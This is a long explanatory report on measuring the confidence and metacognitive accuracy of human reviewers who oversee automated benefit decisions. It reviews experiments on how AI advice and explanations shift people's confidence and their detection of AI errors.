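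Dora gave a rating of 90% to 137 of her 170 right verdicts and 18 of her 30 wrong ones, so her type 2 hit rate is 81% and her type 2 false-alarm rate is 60%. The type 2 curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff between high and low confidence. Dora uses two ratings, so she has only one cutoff, and her curve consists of two straight lines that meet where the false-alarm rate is 60% and the hit rate is 81%.

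The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict of hers has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. There are 170 × 30 = 5,100 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher rating in 1,644 of them, the wrong verdict has it in 594, and the other 2,862 are ties. Counting half the ties gives (1,644 + 1,431) / 5,100, or 0.60. Random ratings would score 0.5, and perfect ones would score 1.

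An area of 0.60 is low, partly because Dora uses only two ratings, which leaves more than half of the pairs tied. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collected published figures for language models answering factual questions, and these cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, its errors may be hard to filter out. In one scenario from the paper, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the model's correct answers.

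The area doesn't depend on how confident a reviewer is overall. If Dora had written 60% wherever she wrote 90%, and 50% wherever she wrote 70%, the area would still be 0.60. But it does depend on how difficult the files are. A reviewer who sees a glaring error is both right and sure, so easy files tend to widen the gap in confidence between her right and wrong verdicts. At the other extreme, as Fleming and Lau point out, someone who is purely guessing is right only by luck and can't tell when.

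In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large existing data sets. The area under the type 2 curve rose steeply as tasks became easier in all three data sets that could test this. If Dora scores 0.60 on this measure and a colleague scores 0.70, the colleague may be better at telling her correct decisions from her errors, or may have had easier files.

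### Meta-d-prime and its ratio to d-prime

Meta-d-prime, or meta-d′, is meant to remove the influence of ability. It is based on an imaginary ideal reviewer whose confidence and verdict rest on exactly the same impression of the file. The further that impression lies from her threshold for flagging, the surer she is. Signal detection theory predicts how her confidence ratings would be distributed for any d′.

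If the ideal reviewer had Dora's d′ of 1.53, the same threshold, and as many 90% ratings as Dora among both her approvals and her flags, she would still miss 20 unjustified refusals. But she would be 90% sure of only about 10 of them, compared with Dora's 14. The area under her type 2 curve would be about 0.69.

Meta-d′ comes from running this calculation backwards. A program searches for the d′ at which an ideal reviewer's ratings would look most like the ones Dora actually gave. For Dora the answer is about 0.8. Dividing it by her real d′ gives a ratio that psychologists call metacognitive efficiency:

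metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′ = 0.8 / 1.53 ≈ 0.5

Dora's ratings are about as informative as those of an ideal reviewer with half her ability. Fleming and Lau take a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the verdicts is lost when people rate their confidence. Rahnev advises against assuming this, because a low ratio can have other causes. For example, Dora might keep changing how sure she has to be to write "90%".

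An experiment on puzzles shows why the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is useful. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results of 151 students and graduates who had to find the missing piece of a pattern. People who solved fewer puzzles also had a lower meta-d′, but their ratio was no lower than anyone else's. They judged their answers as well as the others did, given that they had less evidence to go on, so their lower meta-d′ was not a sign that they lacked insight into their mistakes.

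The method works less well for benefits files than for puzzles that are all equally difficult. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues note in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (2026) that the ratio comes out too high when difficulty varies, and benefits files range from simple sums to the accounts of self-employed people. The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is small, so Rahnev recommends tasks on which people have a d′ above 1.

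Rahnev also excluded anyone who gave the same answer on more than 85% of trials. Dora, who approves exactly 85% of her files, would just avoid exclusion, but most competent reviewers would approve more than that on a workload with 5% errors. If an office wants to calculate meta-d′ at all, it should use the half-and-half set of files from the previous section. Detections, false alarms and a calibration curve for each kind of verdict are more useful for everyday purposes and much easier to explain.

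### Why a correlation between confidence and accuracy misleads

Another option is to calculate a correlation, a number that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The result depends on which kind of correlation is used. If right verdicts count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the ordinary correlation between Dora's confidence and her accuracy, called phi, is 0.18. Memory researchers often prefer gamma, which compares pairs of verdicts and ignores ties. Dora's gamma is (1,644 − 594) / (1,644 + 594), or 0.47. From the same 200 verdicts, one report could describe her confidence as almost unrelated to her accuracy, and another could call the relation fairly strong.

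A correlation also depends on how often a reviewer uses each rating. Suppose two reviewers are perfectly calibrated, so each is right on exactly 90% of the files she marks "90%" and 70% of those she marks "70%". One uses each rating 100 times, and her phi is 0.25. The other marks 190 files "90%" and 10 files "70%", and her phi is 0.14. A 90% rating from either reviewer deserves the same weight, but the correlation makes the second reviewer look worse.

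According to *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, eyewitness researchers traditionally relied on correlations, which could make witnesses' confidence look less informative than it was, but have since turned to calibration curves.

Ordinary correlations also don't detect overconfidence or underconfidence. If Dora lowered every rating by 20 points, her phi would still be 0.18, although she would now be 19.5 points underconfident. A correlation is at most evidence that confidence and accuracy are related, so a manager can't use it to decide what to do with a file marked "90%".

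### Judging calibration on misses alone

Suppose a manager looks at Dora's confidence ratings for her 20 misses. Her average confidence on these files was 84%, and she was right on none of them. The manager concludes that Dora is overconfident by 84 points.

Judging overconfidence from misses alone is an easy mistake to make. A miss is by definition a wrong verdict, so accuracy among misses is always zero and any confidence looks excessive. Using only right verdicts creates the opposite error. Dora's average confidence on her 170 right verdicts was 86%, and her accuracy on them was necessarily 100%, so she would appear underconfident by 14 points.

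To judge Dora's calibration, the manager has to start from her confidence ratings. She approved 140 refusals at 90% confidence. If she were perfectly calibrated, 14 of those approvals would be wrong, and 14 were. She approved another 30 at 70% confidence, where perfect calibration would mean nine wrong approvals, and she had six. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who gave the same ratings would have made 23 wrong approvals, three more than Dora, and would have been 90% confident in 14 of them.

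Statisticians who evaluate forecasts call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist seemed better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

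*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a supermarket example. If an item sold nothing on a given day, its forecast must have been too high, because nobody can forecast negative sales. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and then looking at the outcomes.

Tichy also warns that forecasters adapt to the way others judge them. A forecaster who is blamed only for the disasters she failed to predict has reason to predict disaster every time. Likewise, if the office reprimands reviewers only for confident mistakes, they can protect themselves by writing 60% on every file, which would make their ratings worthless.

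The manager is still right to worry about confident misses. One better way to study them is to calculate the share of approved refusals that were unjustified at each level of confidence. For Dora, this share is 14 out of 140, or 10%, when she is 90% sure, and 6 out of 30, or 20%, when she is 70% sure. The manager can then judge how far to rely on an approved file when nobody knows yet whether the refusal was justified.

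Eyewitness researchers made a similar change. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes a newer kind of curve that leaves out witnesses who picked an innocent stand-in from the line-up. A court wants to know how likely the suspect is to be guilty, and those witnesses didn't identify the suspect.

A low confidence rating doubles the risk that a refusal Dora approved is unjustified, to 20%. But 20% of all refusals in the test are unjustified, so one that she approves with doubts is no safer than one picked at random. And because she seldom has doubts, sending her doubtful approvals to a second reviewer would cover only six of her 20 misses.

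The manager can also compare Dora's confidence on the unjustified refusals she missed with her confidence on those she caught. She was 90% sure of her decision on 14 of the 20 she missed, but on only 11 of the 20 she caught. Her average confidence was 84% on those she missed and 81% on those she caught.

Some of that confidence in her approvals is reasonable, because four fifths of the refusals are justified, so approving is likely to be right even before she opens the file. Even so, the ideal reviewer described earlier would have been 90% sure of about 10 misses and 12 detections. Dora's confidence was little use as a warning that she was missing an unjustified refusal, although with only 20 files in each group, the difference between 14 and 11 could easily be chance.

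### How many files are enough

Dora's percentages come from one batch of files, and another batch would have given somewhat different ones. The table shows how far her long-run figures could plausibly be from her test results. The ranges come from a standard method that produces ranges containing the true figure about 19 times out of 20. The column for 50 files assumes that a quarter as many files would give roughly the same pattern of results.

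| | After 50 files | After 200 files |
|---|---|---|
| Share right when she is 90% sure | 73% to 94% | 82% to 93% |
| Share right when she is 70% sure | 43% to 90% | 59% to 84% |
| Detection rate | 24% to 76% | 35% to 65% |

After 50 files, the office knows almost nothing about Dora's calibration. When she writes 70%, she might be right less than half the time or nine times out of ten. After 200 files, the office can be fairly sure that she is more accurate when she gives her higher rating, but the true difference in accuracy between her two ratings could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points. Her detection rate is still uncertain because it depends on only 40 unjustified refusals.

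Chance also almost always pushes expected calibration error up, because the measure ignores the direction of each gap, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who used the two ratings as often as Dora does would show an average error of about 5 points after 50 files and almost 3 points after 200. Dora's 2 points are therefore as good as anyone could expect, but they don't prove that she is perfectly calibrated. It would also be unfair to compare her figure with that of a colleague who had reviewed only 50 files.

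Using fewer levels of confidence helps a little. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* had to merge seven ranges of confidence into three so that each contained enough answers to analyse.

Measures of metacognitive sensitivity need even more data, because they depend on wrong verdicts, and a good reviewer makes few. Rahnev calculated each measure twice for each person, once from the odd-numbered trials and once from the even-numbered ones. The two results correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials in each half, and at 0.86 with 100. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for studies that compare individuals. Hegeman and colleagues likewise say that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more.

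Even with 400 trials, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was not stable from one day to the next. Agreement between results from different days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure comes from a single data set of 70 people, but it is a good reason not to rank staff by their metacognitive efficiency. Dora's ratio of 0.5 is based on 30 wrong verdicts, so her true ratio could be close to 0 or close to 1.

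The trials in Rahnev's data were quick judgements about images, such as whether a display contained more Xs or Os. Benefits files take much longer. If each one takes 15 minutes, a test of 200 files takes a reviewer 50 hours, and few offices will set aside that much time. An office can test each reviewer on fewer files if it pools their verdicts. If ten people review 50 files each, the office has 500 verdicts, enough for a reasonably precise calibration curve for the office as a whole. That curve describes the average reviewer, so an overconfident reviewer and an underconfident one can cancel each other out. The ten should work on different files where possible, because if they all see the same 50, a single unusual file affects ten verdicts.

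## What tests of reviewers have found

In most experiments on confidence and AI advice, participants judge something themselves, such as a face or a heart sound, and see an AI's answer before or after giving their own. They aren't asked to approve or flag a finished decision. The results are still relevant to the benefits office, because a participant who goes along with a wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake as a reviewer who approves an unjustified refusal.

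### How well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half synthetic. Each face came with a suggestion, "real" or "synthetic", attributed to an AI for some participants and to a human for the others. Participants didn't know that half the suggestions were wrong. They judged each face and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

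Participants were right on 76% of the faces with a correct suggestion and 57% of those with a wrong one. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as the 67% people achieved without suggestions in an earlier study. The supposed source of the suggestions made no detectable difference. In both groups, accuracy rose with confidence, and the researchers concluded that people had fair insight into their own judgements.

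Meta-d′ was much less encouraging, at 0.13 for people with AI suggestions and 0.09 for those with human ones. To compare these figures with d′, readers need to know how the paper defines a hit. Pearson and colleagues count a hit when someone judges a face correctly after a correct suggestion, and a false alarm when someone judges a face wrongly after a wrong suggestion, so in both cases the person has agreed with the suggestion. In most studies of this kind, a hit would instead be calling a synthetic face synthetic.

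So the participants' d′ of 0.90 measures how well they told correct suggestions from wrong ones, which is the skill a reviewer needs. The paper presents it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, but the published averages fit the first interpretation. Participants agreed with 76% of the correct suggestions and 43% of the wrong ones, and z(0.76) − z(0.43) is about 0.9. The paper also reports a bias towards answering "real", but under its definitions the figure would show a bias towards agreement. Participants agreed with 60% of the suggestions, although only half were correct.

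If meta-d′ rests on the same definitions, its ratio to d′ is between 0.1 and 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for Dora. The estimate is rough, because 80 faces per person and a d′ below 1 are both below what Rahnev recommends. Still, the ratio is surprisingly low for a study in which accuracy rose with confidence, possibly because the curve pools everyone's answers. Suppose one person always writes "4" and is right 75% of the time, while another always writes "2" and is right 57% of the time. The pooled curve rises, even though neither person's ratings distinguish her correct answers from her mistakes.

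Asking participants is also a poor way to learn why they agreed with the suggestions. Those who said they had always used the suggestions agreed with only 50 of the 80. They were 62% accurate, compared with 70% for those who said they had ignored the suggestions.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, found a stronger relation between confidence and accuracy. The area under the type 2 curve averaged 0.75 for people without AI and 0.70 for those with an ordinary AI assistant, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups. Both are higher than Dora's 0.60. However, the final test had only six questions, and the calculation had to leave out the 45% of people in these two groups who answered every question correctly or every question incorrectly.

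### Confidence after a disagreement

A reviewer who flags a refusal disagrees with the software. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in this situation in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one part of their second experiment, 86 people each judged whether the two photographs in each of 40 pairs showed the same person. An AI had judged the same pairs, 92.5% of them correctly. Participants saw its answer only if it conflicted with theirs. They then made a final decision and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

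The published percentages work out at about 530 disagreements:

| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Participant kept her answer | 161 right verdicts | 138 wrong verdicts |
| Participant switched to the AI's answer | 31 wrong verdicts | 200 right verdicts |

People were most confident when they correctly rejected the AI's answer and less confident when they wrongly rejected it. Confidence therefore helped indicate whether an answer was right when people had kept their own. It was of little help when they had changed their answer, because those who switched to a correct answer were no more confident than those who ended up with a wrong one.

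Confidence could be a poor guide to which verdicts were right. Answers that people changed to match the AI were right 87% of the time, and answers they kept were right only 54% of the time. Yet participants didn't give the changed answers higher confidence ratings. They seem to have based their ratings on how well their own view of the photographs supported a verdict, and to have given too little weight to the AI's accuracy. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

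The experiment also collected no confidence ratings for the errors that matter most for oversight. In about 66 cases, the participant and the AI independently made the same mistake. Because they agreed, the participant never saw the AI's answer or rated her confidence. These cases made up two thirds of all the errors that participants ended up sharing with the AI. An office that asks reviewers for their confidence only when they object would likewise have no ratings for the errors they miss.

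### Losing confidence in sound judgements

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system gets worse. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI helping them had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

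Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half classified each sound and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their classification.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Participants must therefore have rejected many of its wrong answers, but from the second block onwards they did worse with the AI than people did alone. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the AI's gave up a correct one. Judging alone first didn't protect people. Those who had done so scored 52% in that block after seeing the AI's answers, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answers first.

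After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported the decline.

The physicians' ratings suggest that they failed to correct the failing machine because they had too little confidence in their own judgement, not too much. Among the 24 who first judged each sound without the machine's help, confidence in those unassisted verdicts fell over the experiment, although their accuracy showed no detectable change. They then abandoned some of these verdicts, and in the last block they would have done better to keep them.

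The confidence scale didn't use percentages, so the study can't show how far confidence ended up above or below accuracy. If participants began overconfident, the fall in confidence may have improved their calibration. The study does show a shift towards underconfidence that their performance didn't justify. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Confidence was detectably lower by the third block, and trust by the fourth.

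An example shows why a physician might doubt herself before she doubts the AI. Suppose she is right on 75% of the sounds when she works alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two disagree on about 30% of the sounds when the AI is 90% accurate, half when it is 50% accurate, and three quarters when it is always wrong. She can see the disagreements becoming more common, but without the right answers she can't tell whose mistakes are causing them. If she believes the AI is 96% accurate, she should expect to be right in only one of every nine disagreements.

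The fall in confidence may have other causes. Participants might have become tired, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group worked with an AI that stayed reliable. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, which could have unsettled people even before they saw the AI's answer. This mismatch can't explain why confidence had already fallen by the third block.

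*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Soleimanof and Neufeld with 440 people, in which confidence also fell after conflicting advice. After a short conversation, participants in a money-sharing game predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. They then saw what they believed was an AI's estimate and made a final prediction. A script always set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

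People were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. In the face-matching experiment, people were most confident when they rejected wrong advice. These findings are compatible because that experiment compared final ratings between cases, while Soleimanof and Neufeld compared ratings of the same prediction before and after the advice. For example, a reviewer's confidence might fall from 90% to 75% when she keeps a flag and from 55% to 50% when she withdraws one, so she would lose more confidence in the flag she kept but still be more confident in it.

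People who start out very confident have more room to fall, and some would probably give a lower rating the second time even without advice. The experiment had no group without advice to show how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

Starting confidence also affected whether people moved towards the estimate. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident did so, compared with 14% of the more confident. The difference was smaller when confidence and accuracy were poorly matched, which suggests that well-founded confidence helps people decide when to use the estimate.

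### Gaining confidence from wrong answers

In other experiments, wrong AI advice made people far more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

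In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next experiment, with 812 people, was the only one that measured confidence, which it did on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of its participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

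| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |

Access to the AI nearly doubled people's confidence when money was at stake and multiplied it by about two and a half when it was not. If one reads the ratings as percentages, people without the AI had an average confidence of 30%, close to their accuracy of 28%. With the AI, they were overconfident by 66 points.

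The people who declined also rated their confidence, presumably low, which could explain part of this gap. But even if all of them had written 0, average confidence in the remaining answers without the AI or money would have been only about 36, so the AI must have made people surer of the answers they gave.

Having the AI also made people act on that confidence. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only for people who think they have at least a 50% chance of being right. People with the AI thought their chances were well above that and answered nearly everything, losing an average of about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for those without it. Payment made people consult the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. It didn't detectably make them more willing to decline to answer in this experiment, though reminders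 of the payment before every question had a modest effect in the next one.

The last experiment, with 853 people, comes closest to the benefits reviewer's situation, because the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without money at stake, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%. With money at stake, it fell from 39% to 7%. The researchers didn't ask these people how sure they were.

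The researchers picked questions to make the AI fail, so these figures don't describe ordinary use of AI. Nothing in the task revealed how the questions had been chosen, and people who had mostly received good answers from such systems had reason to expect good ones here. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether people become as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. But they cite similar experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident.

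Good advice can also leave people overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues with 246 and 452 people. Participants solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

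Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. This pattern shrank or disappeared when people used the AI, so a manager couldn't assume that the best performers judged themselves most accurately. However, people estimated their whole score rather than rating single answers.

*Designing Against Deskilling* instead found that people underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by about 0.5 of a question with an ordinary AI assistant and 0.9 without AI. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Using AI therefore does not always lead people to overestimate their performance, though predicting a score on a short test may require a different judgement from rating work just done with an AI's help.

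### Judging the automated decision itself

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts did something closer to the benefits reviewer's job. They said how far they agreed with an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of those ratings contained planted errors. If low agreement counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, below Dora's 1.53. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

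The experts rated how much they agreed, not how confident they were in their own verdicts, so their answers are more like replies to "How likely is it that this refusal is unjustified?" They agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time. The equivalent figure for Dora is 75% if her verdicts are ordered from confident approval to confident flag. Neither figure can be compared with the area under her type 2 curve.

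Recognising an error didn't reliably change what the experts did next. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI's rating was wrong and 17% of the cases where it was right.

The teachers in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* had an easier task, because the errors were plain to see. Each of the 1,339 Greek teachers received one piece of student work with five answers already marked right or wrong. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh for work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and too lenient for work with only one, which deserved 2.

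Teachers who saw the harsh mark gave final marks that were off by an average of 1.4 points when it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. This raw difference is about 14%; the 22% reported earlier is adjusted for differences between the teachers. For the lenient mark, the average error was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, and the label had no detectable effect. Teachers therefore corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones under both labels.

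The experiment didn't collect confidence ratings, so it can't show whether the teachers who left a harsh mark standing were sure it was fair or had doubts and deferred to the AI. It does show that a label can make reviewers correct a visible error less, even when nothing else differs. So a wrong refusal that survives review doesn't prove that the reviewer lacked the skill to spot the mistake.

The teachers also rated the supposed grader's ability, responsibility and other qualities. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was linked most strongly to beliefs about the grader's ability, which suggests that trust played a part. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and may have adjusted them to justify it. The effect appeared mainly among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups are uncertain. An office's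 most technically confident staff may therefore not be the most willing to challenge its software.

People don't always defer to an AI's harsh judgements. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, found that people wrongly rejected an AI's judgement when it confidently classed someone as lying. People may want more support for an accusation of lying than for a low mark. A benefit refusal could resemble a low mark if it rests on an income calculation, or an accusation if it rests on a suspicion of fraud.

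Discrimination is harder to notice than a wrong mark. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. This result would be expected if reviewers face the same problem as with the birthplace file. We can't tell from the study how confident they were.

### What could explain the differences

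The experiments differ in several respects at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't show which is right. Pearson and colleagues chose faces that 64–84% of people had judged correctly in the earlier study, and they suggest that research reporting poor insight may have used harder tasks. That explanation fits the hard-easy effect and the finding that confidence better separates people's right verdicts from their wrong ones when tasks are easier.

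Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. The film questions were very hard, yet people who answered them without the AI had about the right level of confidence on average, and those with the AI were far too confident. In the heart-sound experiment, unassisted accuracy stayed roughly level while confidence fell. In both cases, something about the AI's answers seems to have changed people's confidence.

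Another possible explanation is what people have heard about the system. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they told participants different accuracy rates for an AI whose real accuracy stayed the same. People followed the AI more when they believed it was more accurate. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between studies, because the researchers changed only the claimed accuracy. But the experiment measured reliance on the AI, so it doesn't show that the claim changed people's confidence in themselves.

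In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch summarises, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Feedback on their answers only partly reduced this effect. A system that displays "98% certain" on every refusal might therefore raise a reviewer's confidence even on files she judges without it.

Whether people already held a view that conflicted with the answer they saw may explain the sharpest contrast in these results. Confidence fell in the money-sharing game, where everyone had committed to an answer before seeing a different one, but rose in the film experiment, where people could consult the AI before settling on an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues find the rise puzzling because conflicting advice normally makes people less sure. However, many participants may have had no view for the AI's answer to conflict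 with.

Kokje and colleagues' first experiment supports this idea. When 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it on only 27% of the face pairs, but they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. The researchers infer that people asked when they were unsure, and someone who is unsure has little reason to reject an answer.

The benefits reviewer usually sees the refusal before she has formed her own view of the case. If agreement raises confidence and conflict lowers it, she will tend to be too confident in her approvals, including her misses, and not confident enough in her flags. This prediction is based on other tasks, and individual reviewers may differ. Dora, for example, was overconfident about her flags.

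Average confidence can hide changes in confidence on individual decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made parole decisions both alone and with an AI. Their average confidence did not detectably differ (16.6 alone, 16.4 with the AI), and explanations of the system's fairness had no detectable effect on it either. But they agreed with the AI on only about 59% of decisions, so their confidence could have risen on those and fallen on the rest without changing the average.

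## How explanations change confidence and detection

Software that decides benefit claims can also give the reviewer a reason for each decision. Offices hope the reason will help her catch mistakes, and it can if it contains something she can check against the file. Checking it should make her more accurate, which would justify greater confidence. But an explanation can also make a decision feel reasonable without giving her anything to check, which raises her confidence but not her accuracy.

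In the case of the household, the software counted a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income. The refusal might come with this explanation: "Monthly income €2,100, limit €1,800. Wages €1,600 (March payslip), payment from former employer €500 (bank statement, page 2)." The reviewer turns to page 2, sees that the €500 was redundancy pay, and flags the refusal. If the refusal were correct, the same kind of explanation would let her check the figures and see that they were right, so she could approve the refusal with more confidence.

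Suppose the explanation is: "The household's overall financial position, compared with thousands of similar applications, is inconsistent with eligibility." It sounds thorough but gives the reviewer nothing to look up. It would fit a correct refusal as well as a mistaken one, so it can't help her tell them apart.

If she is right on 80% of such files without an explanation, and 80% confident, the first explanation might raise both figures to 90%, while the second, vague one would raise only her confidence. If the office sends a file to a second reviewer whenever her confidence is below 85%, the vague explanation would also keep her mistakes from reaching that reviewer.

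The first explanation can have the same bad effect if she doesn't open the bank statement, because exact figures and page numbers look reassuring even to someone who never checks them.

### The main kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single decision, and a global explanation describes the system's behaviour as a whole. The table shows what four common kinds of explanation might look like for the same refused household.

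| Kind | Example | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights, which show how strongly each piece of information pushed the decision | Income: strongly towards refusal. Length of residence: slightly towards approval | Whether income should count against this household, but only if she works out the income herself or the chart prints the figure |
| Counterfactual, which gives a small change that would have reversed the decision | "With a monthly income below €1,800, the application would have succeeded" | Whether the household already meets that condition |
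| Written reasons, from a single sentence to a one-sided argument or the full record of an AI agent's actions | "Income is over the limit because of a €500 payment from a former employer" | Each claim that she can trace to a document |
| Fairness statement, which compares the system's results for different groups | "Among eligible applicants, the system wrongly refuses 6% of those born abroad and 2% of the rest" | Nothing in this file |

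Local explanations became popular partly because researchers expected them to warn people about doubtful cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) suggest that when a model is unsure, its explanation may show no feature standing out, and a reader who sees this may hesitate to trust the prediction. They tested this by asking people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations had no perceivable effect on whether people trusted the model in the right cases. Showing people how often the model was right about similar individuals did improve this, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate.

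Zhang and colleagues also point out a weakness in some of the more favourable studies. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51%. Anything that persuaded people to follow that AI would have improved their accuracy, even if it made them worse at noticing its mistakes. Readers therefore learn little about oversight from an explanation's effect on overall accuracy unless the researchers also report what people did when the AI was wrong.

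### Separating the explanation from the answer

Reviewers normally see an explanation together with the decision it explains, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed their minds. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed them one at a time. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which one panel of a visual pattern was missing. The students chose an answer alone, could revise it after seeing an AI's answer, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at every step.

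| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by 13 points but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, and it did not help them reject bad advice. Based on the published percentages for 206 of the judgements, the AI was wrong in 98, and the students got 33 of those right both before and after the explanation. In the other 108, where the AI was right, the students got 70 right before the explanation and 67 after it.

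One would expect this pattern if the explanations mainly reassured people. But 27 students are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Because every student saw an explanation at the last step, a third look at the puzzle might have raised confidence even without an explanation. A five-point scale also can't show whether the students ended up overconfident. Over all three steps, their accuracy rose a good deal and their confidence only a little, so the AI's answer may have improved their calibration.

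In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles, some of them with help from an AI that was right on six of the ten. Students without the AI got 25% right. Those with it got 54% to 61%, and the researchers detected no difference between showing the answer alone and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Students who saw written explanations recovered from 16% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, but with 20 people in each group that gap could be due to chance.

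The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had counted whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. This rule still needs a test with new people, because they calculated its accuracy afterwards from the answers of the students who saw probabilities.

### Explanations that helped

The same researchers got a very different result with verbal logic questions. They gave 80 students questions from the American law school admission test, and again chose them so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

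| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

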